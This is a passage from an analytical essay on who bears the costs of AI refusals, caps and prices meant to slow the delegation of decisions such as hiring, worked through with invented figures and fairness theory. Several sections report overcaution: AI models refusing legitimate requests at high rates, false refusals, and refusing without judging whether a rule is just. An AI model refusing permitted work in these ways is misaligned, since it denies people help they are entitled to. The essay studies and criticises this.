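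Proposals that directly limit automated decisions are less specific about who would bear the costs. Kulveit and colleagues want human oversight of critical decisions, which amounts to a cap of zero on fully automated ones, but they don't specify which decisions are critical or estimate the cost to different employers. If hiring were included, the charity manager would have to make all three of her choices herself, and the large employer would have to make all 2,000 of its own. The large employer would have more work, but it could hire people to do it.

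## Refusals, a cap and a price compared on the same thousand requests

It is easiest to see who bears the costs of refusals, a cap and a price when each stops the same number of requests from the same people, as in the following example with invented numbers.

Suppose 900 ordinary users, like the charity manager, make one request each. The requests are spread evenly in value from $0 to $8, averaging $4, and a workaround would cost $10. Ten determined users, like the company manager, make ten requests each. Each of these requests is worth $50, and a workaround costs $1. That makes 1,000 requests in total, and each rule is meant to stop 90 of them.

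Under the refusal rule, the AI system declines 10 percent of ordinary requests and 30 percent of determined ones. The cap cuts a random 9 percent of each group's requests, and nobody can evade it. The price is 80 cents per request, and the government divides the revenue equally among the 910 people. The table also includes a tradable cap, which gives each person a permit for one request and lets them sell it.

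| Rule | Ordinary requests stopped | Determined requests stopped | Ordinary users | Determined users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 0 | lose $360 | lose $30 | lose $390 |
| 9% cut | 81 | 9 | lose $324 | lose $450 | lose $774 |
| 80-cent price with equal rebate | 90 | 0 | gain $36 | lose $72 | lose $36 |
| One tradable permit each | 90 | 0 | gain $36 | lose $72 | lose $36 |

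### The arithmetic

The system refuses 90 ordinary requests. Nobody pays $10 to get a refused request through when it is worth at most $8, so all 90 users give up and lose 90 × $4 = $360. The system also refuses 30 determined requests, and those users spend 30 × $1 = $30 to get the help elsewhere. Ordinary users bear 92 percent of the cost, even though the system refuses determined users at three times the rate.

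The 9 percent cut is the only rule in the table that stops any requests from determined users. It stops nine of them, at a cost of 9 × $50 = $450, and 81 ordinary requests, at a cost of 81 × $4 = $324. Under this rule, determined users bear 58 percent of the cost.

Under the 80-cent price, a tenth of ordinary users drop their requests because the help is worth less than that to them. They lose 90 × $0.40 = $36 worth of help. The other 810 pay $648. The determined users pay $80, since 80 cents is cheaper than a $1 workaround. The $728 in revenue is shared equally among the 910 people, at 80 cents each. Ordinary users receive $720, which leaves them $36 ahead after the $648 in charges and the $36 of lost help. Determined users get back $8 of their $80.

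Under the price, the 810 ordinary users who keep asking each pay 80 cents and get 80 cents back. The whole gain goes to the other 90, who gave up requests worth 40 cents on average and received 80 cents each. Under refusals, 810 ordinary users lose nothing and 90 lose an average of $4 each, so hardly any of them lose an amount near the overall average of 40 cents.

Permits lead to the same result through trading. The determined users start with ten permits and want 90 more. At 80 cents each, exactly 90 ordinary users would rather sell a permit than make a request, so they receive $72 and give up $36 worth of help.

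Economists who study carbon emissions have found the same equivalence. In *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments*, Stavins (2022) concludes that comparable taxes and permit systems have similar and sometimes fully equivalent results, and that their main differences come from design details. Sinden (2011) describes two climate policies that closely resemble the last two rows of the table. In one, the government auctions permits and pays everyone an equal dividend. In the other, it gives permits to individuals, who sell them to fossil fuel producers.

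Goulder and Schein (2013), in *Carbon Taxes vs. Cap and Trade*, show how a tax could match any distribution of costs that free permits produce. The government would exempt a certain amount of each firm's emissions from the tax and let firms sell exemptions they don't need. Firms must be able to sell them for this to work. If each person in the example had one tax-free request that she couldn't sell, no ordinary user would have a reason to drop hers. The determined users would pay 90 × $0.80 = $72, and the tax wouldn't prevent any requests.

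If permits could not be resold, each determined user could make only one request. As a group, determined users would lose 90 × $50 = $4,500, while ordinary users would lose nothing.

### Why a random cut costs so much

The price stops the 90 least valuable requests, so the value lost is the smallest possible for 90 requests. It is half of 90 × $0.80, or $36. Economists call this loss the Harberger triangle, after its shape on a graph of supply and demand. The random cut loses $738 more because it also stops requests worth $7 or $50.

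*Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) estimates this extra cost for the US gasoline shortage of February 1974, which was also about 9 percent and occurred while the government controlled oil prices. The gasoline didn't go to the people who valued it most, and the paper puts the resulting loss at between 1 and 9 times the Harberger triangle. In the invented example, the extra cost is about 20 times the triangle, mainly because a determined request is worth more than six times as much as any ordinary one.

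The 1974 shortage was also uneven. More than 90 percent of the gas stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts were rationing fuel or had run out, while stations in Idaho, Montana and three other states reported no problems. Albrecht and colleagues explain that sellers earned the same controlled price everywhere, so a tiny difference in delivery costs could determine which places got fuel.

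An AI provider under a cap could behave similarly if it couldn't raise its prices. It might serve large accounts first because they are cheaper to manage. All 90 stopped requests would then come from ordinary users, who would lose $360. If it served small accounts first, the determined users would lose $4,500. A law that only requires 90 requests to be stopped could therefore cost anything from $36 to $4,500, depending on which requests the provider refuses.

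### Changing the rebate and the chance to evade

Who bears the losses depends less on the type of rule than on how easily determined users can evade it and what happens to the revenue. The next table varies these features one or two at a time, as well as how accurately the system refuses. All losses are calculated after any rebate.

| Rule | Requests stopped | Ordinary users lose | Determined users lose |
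|---|---|---|---|
| 80-cent price, no rebate | 90 | $684 | $80 |
| 80-cent price, rebate also goes to 910 non-users | 90 | $324 | $76 |
| 80-cent price, rebate based on past use | 90 | $29 | $7 |
| 9% cut, determined users evade it for $1 | 81 | $324 | $9 |
| $1.20 price with equal rebate, determined users evade it for $1 | 135 | $91 | $90 |
| Refusals, but of only 1% of ordinary requests | 9 | $36 | $30 |

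Without a rebate, ordinary users lose the $648 they pay and the $36 of help they give up. That $684 is 90 percent of the $764 total cost, almost the same share as under refusals but nearly twice as many dollars. Unlike under refusals, the government now has $728 to spend. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that tax revenue doesn't automatically reach the people a policy is meant to help. Unless the law reserves the money for them, it can go to unrelated spending.

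A rebate can also be spread too widely to make up for ordinary users' losses. If half of the population doesn't use AI and everyone gets an equal share, each person receives 40 cents. The ordinary users' loss is then $684 − $360 = $324, and the non-users collect $364 without giving anything up. That may be fair if the non-users also lose influence when others delegate, but an equal rebate doesn't guarantee a gain for ordinary users of AI.

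If the government instead pays people in proportion to their past requests, ordinary users get 90 percent of the revenue, or $655, and lose $29. Determined users get $73 of their $80 back. The price stops the same 90 requests and causes the same $36 of lost help, but ordinary users now bear four-fifths of that loss.

Estimates for carbon taxes show that the rebate can matter just as much to real households. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Pricing 104* (2020) models a US tax of $45 per ton of carbon dioxide. Before the revenue is returned, higher spending on energy and other goods leaves the average household in every income fifth worse off. With an equal rebate, the average household gains in every fifth except the richest. But differences within an income group can be almost as large as those between groups, so some poor households still lose. *The Equity and Efficiency of Carbon Taxation*,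 which compares four models across several regions, finds that equal payments usually help poorer people more than cuts in labour taxes do.

Evasion can shift the burden just as far. If determined users can evade the 9 percent cut for $1 per request, their cost falls from $450 to $9. Ordinary users still lose $324, so their share of the total cost rises from 42 to 97 percent. The cut then has the same defect as the refusals, and it stops only 81 requests.

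A price resists evasion better, but only while it is lower than the cost of a workaround. At a tax of $1.20 per request, the determined users switch to an untaxed model for $1 per request. Of the ordinary users, 135 drop requests worth $81 in total, and the other 765 pay $918 in tax. An equal rebate returns $908 of this to ordinary users, leaving them $91 worse off overall. If the determined users had also paid the tax, the larger rebate would have left ordinary users $28 better off.

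The loss to society also grows, because the $100 determined users spend on workarounds is wasted, unlike the $80 they paid in tax at the lower price. Irwin and colleagues want to make evasion harder by having cloud companies check AI providers' token counts. If that fails, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model and, as a last resort, require providers to let auditors inspect their systems. These checks could raise the highest price determined users would pay, unless they host their own models.

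Which company hands over a tax to the government can also change who bears it, although it makes no difference in the simplest economic models. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016), in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, found that it matters when some companies can evade the tax more easily than others. When American states moved the collection of diesel taxes from retailers to companies further up the supply chain, consumers paid substantially more of the tax. Collecting a charge from AI providers instead of from the employers who use their models might likewise reduce evasion while raising what customers pay.

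Permits and prices also stop being equivalent when the government misjudges how much people value the help. Suppose ordinary requests are really worth from $0 to $16. An 80-cent price would then stop only 45 of them. Permits would still stop 90, but their price would have to rise to $1.60 for enough people to sell. Determined users wouldn't pay that if they had a $1 workaround. At $1, about 56 ordinary users would sell their permits, and the determined users would make their other 34 requests on an untaxed model.

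The workaround therefore acts as a ceiling on the price of a permit. Goulder and Schein favour a deliberate ceiling or floor in carbon markets, partly because it prevents large swings in price. But unlike an official ceiling, a workaround can't raise revenue for a rebate.

### Making refusals more accurate

Suppose the provider means to refuse only the kind of request that determined users make, so every refusal of an ordinary request is a false refusal. If the provider cuts false refusals from 10 percent to 1 percent, ordinary users lose 9 × $4 = $36 of the total $66 loss, and their share falls from 92 to 55 percent. But the refusals now stop only nine requests, down from 90, because all 90 were refused by mistake.

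The system would have to refuse determined requests at 36 times the rate of ordinary ones for the two groups to bear equal costs, because refusing everything would cost ordinary users 900 × $4 = $3,600 and determined users 100 × $1 = $100.

Nobody has tested the models in Martorell and colleagues' benchmark on these invented users, but the benchmark's average refusal rates give some sense of scale. If the system refused ordinary users at the 3.1 percent rate for requests to gain power, and determined users at the 23.6 percent rate for requests to take power, ordinary users would bear $112 of the $135 cost, or 83 percent.

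Specialists can face much higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and found refusal rates between 0.6 and 94.9 percent. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of those, more than the 51.9 percent of borderline prompts it refused. At those two rates, ordinary users in the example would lose about $2,084 and determined users $52.

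Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that false refusals are already rare in some models, but they may not be as rare when a system refuses for the sake of the total. The charity manager and the company manager can paste in the same kind of applications and ask for the same ranking. If the system can't tell the two groups apart and refuses 10 percent of requests from each, ordinary users bear $360 of the $370 cost.

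### When some requests do more damage

So far, every request has counted equally. Suppose an ordinary user's request does one unit of damage to human control and a determined user's does ten, perhaps because it affects a much larger organisation. The thousand requests then do 900 + 1,000 = 1,900 units of damage. Refusals and the 80-cent price each prevent 90 units, a little under 5 percent. The 9 percent cut prevents 81 + (9 × 10) = 171 units if nobody can evade it, but only 81 if determined users can.

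The cut looks much better by this measure, but it is still an expensive way to prevent those 171 units. A price of $1.52 would prevent just as many by stopping 171 ordinary requests worth $130 in total. Determined users would spend $100 evading the price, so the total loss would be $230 instead of $774. After an equal rebate, ordinary users would lose $142 under the price, compared with $324 under the cut.

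Raising the price for everyone can prevent at most 900 units of damage from ordinary requests, because that is all the damage they do. To prevent more, a government would have to stop some determined requests. Faivre and Cen note that a corrective tax should roughly equal the harm done by each additional unit of the taxed activity, which here suggests charging determined users ten times as much, or $8 per request. They would evade that charge for $1. Even if they couldn't, they would pay $8 to keep help worth $50, and the government would collect $800 without stopping any of their requests. Faivre and Cen acknowledge this as a general weakness of taxes, since a firm may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as long as doing so is profitable.

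One permit per person, with no resale, would stop 90 determined requests and prevent 900 units of damage without taking anything from ordinary users. It would cost the determined users $4,500, so they would have a strong incentive to get around it. If they found a way to do so for $1 per request, they would pay $90 and the permits would prevent no damage.

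## Whether an uneven burden makes refusals unfair

In the thousand-request example, ordinary users bore 92 percent of the burden of refusals, although the system refused determined users three times as often. A defender of refusals could accept that figure and still call the policy fair, because everyone faced the same rule and some people had other ways to get what they wanted. The strength of that defence depends on what fairness requires of a rule and what kind of request the rule stops.

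### The case for refusals and the objection to it

The case that refusals are fair rests on three premises:

1. The same rule covers everyone. A charity manager and a company manager who send the same request get the same answer.
2. The rule falls on the request that contributes to the loss of human control. It leaves alone the same person's letters and translations, which a tax on all AI use would not.
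3. The system can take context into account. It can refuse to help a minister arrest judges and still help a novelist who is writing about such a minister.

If all three hold, people bear a burden only when they do the thing that causes the harm, and everyone who does it is in the same position.

Each premise is only partly true. One rule covers everyone who uses a given provider's product, but models differ greatly in what they refuse. The rule also affects requests that only resemble delegated hiring, such as checking a job advertisement for bias. And the context of one chat doesn't show a system how much everyone else is delegating.

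*Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and concluded that models refuse without judging whether the rule deserves enforcement. Such a model might treat an employee who wants to get round a ban on discussing her pay much like one who wants to get round a fire regulation. People used to share advice about bad rules in public forums, where others could find it. *Blind Refusal* warns that this public record will stop growing if people ask models privately instead and the models refuse to answer. That would itself reduce human control, since working round bad rules is one way people push back against institutions.

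The objection is to how refusals divide the burden. People who pay for something that protects them all might split the cost by how much each contributes to the danger, how much each benefits, or how much each can afford. Refusals follow none of these principles and instead burden whoever finds a workaround hard relative to what the request is worth.

The burden may be less unfair than it looks when compared with the damage each group's requests do. Ordinary users make 90 percent of the requests in the example, so if every request does equal damage, their 92 percent share of the burden is close to proportional. But if a determined user's request does ten times as much damage, ordinary users cause 47 percent of the damage and still bear 92 percent of the burden. The strength of this part of the objection therefore depends on how much more damage a large employer's delegation does, which nobody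 seems to have measured.

### Three different complaints

People who call the burden unfair may mean that it is arbitrary. For example, two managers with equally good reasons might ask for the same thing, and one might end up without it because of how she phrased her request or because she didn't know about a particular website. Researchers could test this by sending matched requests from comparable users and checking whether those who end up without help differ in any way that should matter. One model refused the *Encanto* prompt nine times out of ten, which suggests that chance sometimes determines whether a request is refused.

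Critics who call the burden unfair may mean that it falls on the worse off. Supporting that claim requires data on refused users' incomes and education, and on what they did next. The users who have trouble getting around a refusal aren't always poor. A retired surgeon may know of only one chatbot, while a student with little money may run models on an old laptop. Refusal rates in current models don't appear to vary much with users' education, so the complaint has to rest on differences in how hard it is to get around a refusal, and the evidence for those differences is mostly indirect.

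The most serious objection would be that the burden protects no one. To test this, researchers would have to measure delegation itself rather than count refusals. They could track the share of posts that human committees fill before and after providers adopted the rule, and compare the change with that at employers whose providers had no such rule. If delegation didn't fall, even an equal burden would be unjustified. If it fell a lot, an uneven burden might be worth accepting unless another measure could achieve as much and spread the burden more fairly.

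### Whether evasion is only the evader's fault

A defender of refusals can argue that if someone gets around one, that person is at fault and the rule is still fair. Locks stop careless thieves and hardly slow down professional ones, but few people think this makes locks unfair to careless thieves. Laws against fraud also catch clumsy fraudsters more often than clever ones.

This argument works when the act is already wrong. The company manager who sends his applications to a second provider breaks no law and no promise, so it isn't obvious that he has wronged anybody. The defender needs to explain why the manager had a duty to stop.

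One possible source is the principle of fair play, which the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed to explain why people should obey the law. Simmons describes both versions in *Justification and Legitimacy*. For Hart, people who limit their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right that others who benefit do the same. Rawls adds that the scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and need nearly everyone's cooperation, and that the duty applies to people who have accepted its benefits.

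Simmons doubts that the scheme must need nearly everyone's cooperation for breaking its rules to be unfair. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered theirs. A member who waters his lawn does no harm, but he still takes advantage of neighbours who follow the rule. If this is right, the company manager can't excuse himself by pointing out that one ranking makes no difference to human control.

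However, the company manager doesn't belong to a scheme as the gardener does. He and the charity manager just happen to be customers of the provider that wrote the rule. *Taking up the slack?* examines how justice applies when some people shirk a shared responsibility, and it starts from a situation in which each person knows their fair share. Nobody has told the company manager his. If employers in his city had agreed, or a legislature had required, that people make at least four-fifths of hiring decisions, he would know his share, and going to another provider would be unfair to everyone who complied.

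He might also object that he never asked for the benefit. Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving one. In his example, a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer and stronger. The man has received a benefit but hasn't accepted it. Roughly, Simmons counts a benefit as accepted if the person wanted it, tried to get it, or at least didn't try to avoid it. A company manager who is glad that people still run his country's institutions would probably meet that test, so the lack of a scheme is the bigger problem.

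Fair play also gives the charity manager grounds to complain about the rule. Simmons finds it fair that people who benefit more carry more of the burdens. According to Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights*, Hart thinks mutual restrictions can bind people without their consent because they restore equal freedom. If one manager can escape a restriction for a dollar and another can't, the restriction makes freedom less equal.

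Even where evaders do wrong, the people who chose the rule are partly responsible for the result. If a town puts a toll booth on the main road and leaves an open lane beside it, the drivers who pay can complain about both the drivers who use the lane and the town.

### Taking up the slack

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that when some people neglect a duty of beneficence (a duty to help others), the rest shouldn't have to do more. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes him: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." His *compliance condition* holds that a principle of beneficence shouldn't require more of anyone than it would if everyone complied.

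Evasion alone doesn't violate Murphy's condition, because the charity manager loses $4 whether or not the company manager gets around his refusal. Evasion matters when the provider makes up for it by refusing more requests. If everyone gave up after a refusal, the provider could stop 90 of the thousand requests by refusing 9 percent of each group's requests, including 81 from ordinary users. Because determined users don't give up, all 90 have to come from ordinary users. Murphy's condition would rule out the nine extra refusals but not the other 81.

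If determined requests do ten times the damage of ordinary ones, refusing ordinary requests has to make up a much larger shortfall. To prevent as much damage as a 9 percent cut would under full compliance, the provider would have to stop 171 ordinary requests, more than twice the ordinary users' fair share.

Murphy doesn't call such extra demands unfair in the usual sense, because they apply to everyone equally. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, disagrees. He describes a prisoner who does a month's extra work for extra rations, after which the warden demands another month. The warden can't defend himself by saying that he treats every prisoner this way. In Horton's view, fairness also requires dividing a common task among everyone who should contribute, not only those who do. His argument weakens the first premise of the case for refusals, because a rule worded the same for everyone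 can still be unfair.

Horton treats this unfairness as a matter of degree. In one example, two passers-by, Jane and John, find two drowning children. Each could save one with little sacrifice, but John refuses. Murphy concludes that Jane need not save the second child, which Horton finds very hard to believe. He thinks an objection based on fair shares is weak when the extra burden is small and a life is at stake, and stronger as the burden grows. *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) adds that the people still in need shouldn't suffer for others' failings either, and that they have much more to lose.

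Four dollars is also a small cost. But Jane's effort saves a child, while stopping one more ranking at a charity prevents a tiny part of a loss that may happen anyway. The comparison supports asking ordinary users to do extra only if their combined effort provides real protection.

### Refusals as a lottery

Another reply is that refusals are partly a matter of chance, but that this doesn't make them unfair. People often draw lots when there isn't enough of something to go round.

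Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains and defends the philosopher John Broome's theory of when this is fair. For Broome, a person has a *claim* to a good when someone owes it to her, and fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but would waste the medicine. A lottery is less fair than that, because only one patient gets the dose, but it is fairer than just handing the dose to one of them, because each has the same chance.

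Refusals could work like a fair lottery among ordinary users. If a society can safely allow only 910 of the thousand delegations, some people must go without help, and refusing one ordinary request in ten at random gives each of the 900 ordinary users the same chance. The determined users have an advantage because, although the system refuses 30 percent of their requests, they can try again for a dollar and always get help in the end. The lottery also isn't random if a model refuses requests that use the vocabulary of a particular job, because the same recruiters will then be refused every time.

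Broome's theory also requires us to ask who has a claim. Piller points out that someone who needs an onion for dinner doesn't have a claim on everybody who owns one. A provider may owe the charity manager no more than its terms promise. If so, she can't say the provider failed to respect her claim, even if she regrets the refusal. A tenant who needs help to keep her home might have a stronger claim, though it isn't clear that her claim is on an AI company.

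When claims differ in strength, Broome proposes a lottery that gives people with stronger claims a better chance. His critic Brad Hooker finds this implausible. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, Hooker sees no reason to give the second person even one chance in a thousand. Piller replies that Broome's theory recommends a lottery only when claims are close in strength. On both views, the tenant should meet fewer refusals than a manager who asks for a ranking just because the option is there. A burden that depends on how hard it is to work around a refusal doesn't reliably favour her.

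Piller notes that two competing firms might each prefer a public resource to go to neither of them, so it may seem less perverse to count nobody getting the good as perfectly fair. The two managers could be competitors too. If both want the same applicant, the charity may still be reading applications by hand when the company makes its offer. The charity manager would then lose more than the $4 of help, and she might prefer a rule that stopped both of them to one that stopped only her.

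### Who gives up what for whose benefit

Perhaps ordinary people bear more of the burden of refusals because they also benefit more from them. A rich owner of AI systems may keep some influence whatever happens to committees and elections, while most people's influence depends on institutions needing their work and consent. Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon map of Chicago on which people in a downtown neighbourhood with violent crime plead for stronger police powers, while the American Civil Liberties Union objects from the suburbs. People close to a danger may accept limits that seem excessive to those farther away.

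In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, Waldron distinguishes two kinds of trade-off between liberty and safety. In an *intra-personal* trade-off, each person gives up some liberty and gets some safety in return, as with seat belts or airport security checks. In an *inter-personal* trade-off, some people lose the liberty and others get the safety. Waldron's example is a passenger who sees Muslim men praying before a flight and makes a fuss until the airline removes the men.

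Refusals would resemble airport security if everyone met one now and then. An ordinary user who lost an average of 40 cents per request might think that a small price for keeping her say at work and in her town. But if recruiters at small organisations meet most of the refusals, while large companies avoid them and still benefit from the institutions that refusals preserve, some people bear the burden for the benefit of others.

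Waldron accepts some inter-personal bargains, since politics regularly produces winners and losers, as when a new highway ruins restaurants along the old road. But he is troubled by trading away rights, such as freedom from detention without trial, because rights are meant to limit what others can demand of a person. When an AI system refuses to rank job applicants, the user's loss is much more like the restaurants' loss of passing customers. Refusing to help someone write a protest flyer is more serious because it bears on free expression, although she can still write the flyer herself.

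The claim that ordinary people gain most is also true only if refusals preserve some human control. If the largest employers delegate as much to AI systems as before, ordinary people's greater stake in human control is a reason to want a rule that binds those employers.

### Power grabs and taking part in a wrong

The minister who wants to postpone an election and arrest judges has no claim to help, so he can't complain that a minister with more staff got the same plan elsewhere. In this case, whoever evades the rule is at fault, and the uneven burden on people who make such requests is no reason to drop it.

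One reason to refuse is that an AI system shouldn't take part in a wrong. This reason holds even if the refusal doesn't stop the wrongdoer, and no matter who bears the burden of it. A prison guard who won't beat a prisoner is right to refuse even if a colleague will do it instead. Waldron similarly rules out torture, even if it is the only way to find a bomb before it explodes.

Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, thinks Waldron moves too quickly between asking whether the law should ever permit torture and asking whether a particular person should ever commit it, since the answers may differ. She finds few reasons for his moral absolutism that don't depend on Christian conviction, and considers it naive advice for people with political power. She also observes that the reasons he gives are mostly practical, including that people are most tempted to torture when they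 are afraid, angry or panicking.

A developer writing rules for millions of conversations is closer to a lawmaker than to the guard, and the practical reason applies well to its case. The minister can invent an emergency, and the system can't check his story. An exception for emergencies would let through anyone who could describe one convincingly. So someone who shares Mendus's doubts about moral absolutes can still want a flat rule against helping with power grabs.

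### Harmless delegation and mistakes

The guard's reason doesn't extend to the hiring manager, because choosing an applicant isn't wrong. A defender could answer that joining in a collective harm is wrong even when one person's part is too small to notice. That is plausible for Simmons's gardener, who wrongs neighbours keeping to a shared rule. But without such a rule, an AI system that ranks the applicants is helping with a lawful act that does perhaps a millionth of the total damage.

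A law or an agreement among employers that reserved hiring decisions for people would change this. A system that made the choice would then be helping someone break the rule, and the company manager who switched providers would be taking advantage of those who complied. A developer that introduces the refusals before such a rule exists has a much weaker answer when the charity manager asks why she should go without the help.

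She could also ask whether the developer had a less restrictive option. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a test that the philosopher Kathleen Creel applies to hiring algorithms. People whom a system shuts out can reasonably reject it if a feasible alternative would impose little burden and shut out fewer people, without shifting the exclusion to others. By that standard, the charity manager could reject a flat refusal if a summary of the applications would protect the committee's choice about as well.

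False refusals have no such defence. The provider's own rules allow the request, so the user has some claim to an answer, and refusing her protects nobody. A rule isn't unfair just because it sometimes leads to false refusals, since courts and tax offices make mistakes too. But the provider has a duty to keep mistakes rare and to give users an easy way to challenge them.

### Whether caps and prices are any fairer

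A cap does not account for need. If every charity may delegate a fifth of its hiring, one with two hundred applicants per post and no staff to read the applications gets the same share as one with five applicants and plenty of time. A price favours the rich, who can pay to keep help that others need just as much.

Legislators can correct both faults because they can see who is poor or overworked. They can add a hardship exemption to a cap or pay back the revenue from a price. Refusals give an advantage to people who are skilled at using AI systems, and this is harder to correct because no official record shows who those people are. A refusal also raises no money to compensate anyone. For harmless delegation, a cap on employers or a price with a rebate therefore looks fairer than refusals, provided inspectors can enforce it against large employers.

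The order reverses for power grabs, because only a refusal depends on what the request is for. Under a cap, the minister could use his yearly allowance to plan his coup, and under a price he could buy the plan.

### The same rule at every provider

Providers could make the burden of refusals more even by agreeing on one rule. That would make it harder for the company manager to work around a refusal, while the charity manager, who already gives up, would be no better or worse off. This is fairer in Broome's sense, though it achieves equality only by making the company manager worse off.

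A shared rule raises a worry that philosophers and computer scientists also have about hiring software. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes how the same people can face the same errors everywhere when many employers rely on similar data or models. Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that this *systemic exclusion* is unfair even if the software is accurate overall.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm doesn't have to leave more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates go without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or not. They concede that a shared algorithm can leave more people without work when firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because different algorithms would give each candidate several chances to pass.

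AI refusals are like the threshold, because there is no fixed number of answers to give out. If three providers each wrongly refuse 5 percent of permitted requests, a user who tries all three goes without an answer about once in 8,000 such requests when the providers' mistakes are independent, but once in 20 when all three use the same classifier. The difference matters only to people who try other providers, as a charity manager with a permitted request and a free second chatbot might.

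Providers can avoid some of this by sharing the written rule but using their own models and classifiers. If three providers each correctly refuse 90 percent of forbidden requests, and their mistakes are independent, all three would refuse 73 percent of those requests, while a permitted request that one refuses by mistake would usually succeed at another. In practice, some of the same phrases probably trigger refusals in different models, so their mistakes would overlap more. Bias is easier to detect and remove in a single classifier, however, an advantage Hedden and Raghavan also see in a single hiring algorithm.

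Whatever commercial providers agreed among themselves, employers could still use open-weight models, and the cost per ranking is lowest for the employers that delegate the most. A common rule among providers would restrict employers that have no engineer or don't want to make the effort, but it might barely affect the largest users. Restricting them too would require a duty on employers themselves, as with the employer cap.

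### Appeals against mistaken refusals

An appeal helps the people who need it most if it takes little time. Suppose the charity manager is wrongly refused and can appeal, which takes $1 worth of her time and succeeds three times in four. Her expected loss falls from $4 to $2, which is the $1 for appealing plus a one-in-four chance of losing the $4. The company manager gains nothing from the appeal because his workaround also costs $1 and always works. But if appealing requires a form that takes $5 worth of her time, the charity manager gives up as before.

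*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, concludes that explaining an occasional refusal may improve the experience but is unlikely to make up for refusing too often. Participants were dissatisfied with individual refusals, but their overall ratings of the systems did not differ across the study's conditions, so a provider that tracks only overall ratings could miss their dissatisfaction. The study concerns systems that decline when they might give a wrong answer, and users may react differently when the reason is a rule.

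Appeals would also show the provider where its rule goes wrong, so correcting one refusal could prevent many similar ones. But the people who appeal may not be typical. After the disability office closings, applications fell most among people with the least education, and a complicated appeals process could discourage the same people. Providers would therefore also need to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

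*Terrorizing Criminal Law*, a response to Waldron's book, argues that his analysis calls for closer attention to the costs of counter-terrorism policies, particularly those that governments pursue outside the criminal process. People charged with a crime get a hearing, but a user whose request is refused gets one only if the provider offers it. A provider that judges appeals against its own system also has some interest in finding that the system was right. An outside reviewer would be more credible but probably too slow and expensive for a $4 request, so the reviewer might instead check a sample of the provider's decisions.

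An appeal can only correct how a rule is applied. Under a ban on delegated hiring, the charity manager could truthfully say that her request was harmless, but so could everyone else, and a reviewer who accepted that argument from her would have no reason to reject it from them. She would have to take her objection to whoever wrote the rule, which is easier with a legislature she can vote out than with a company.
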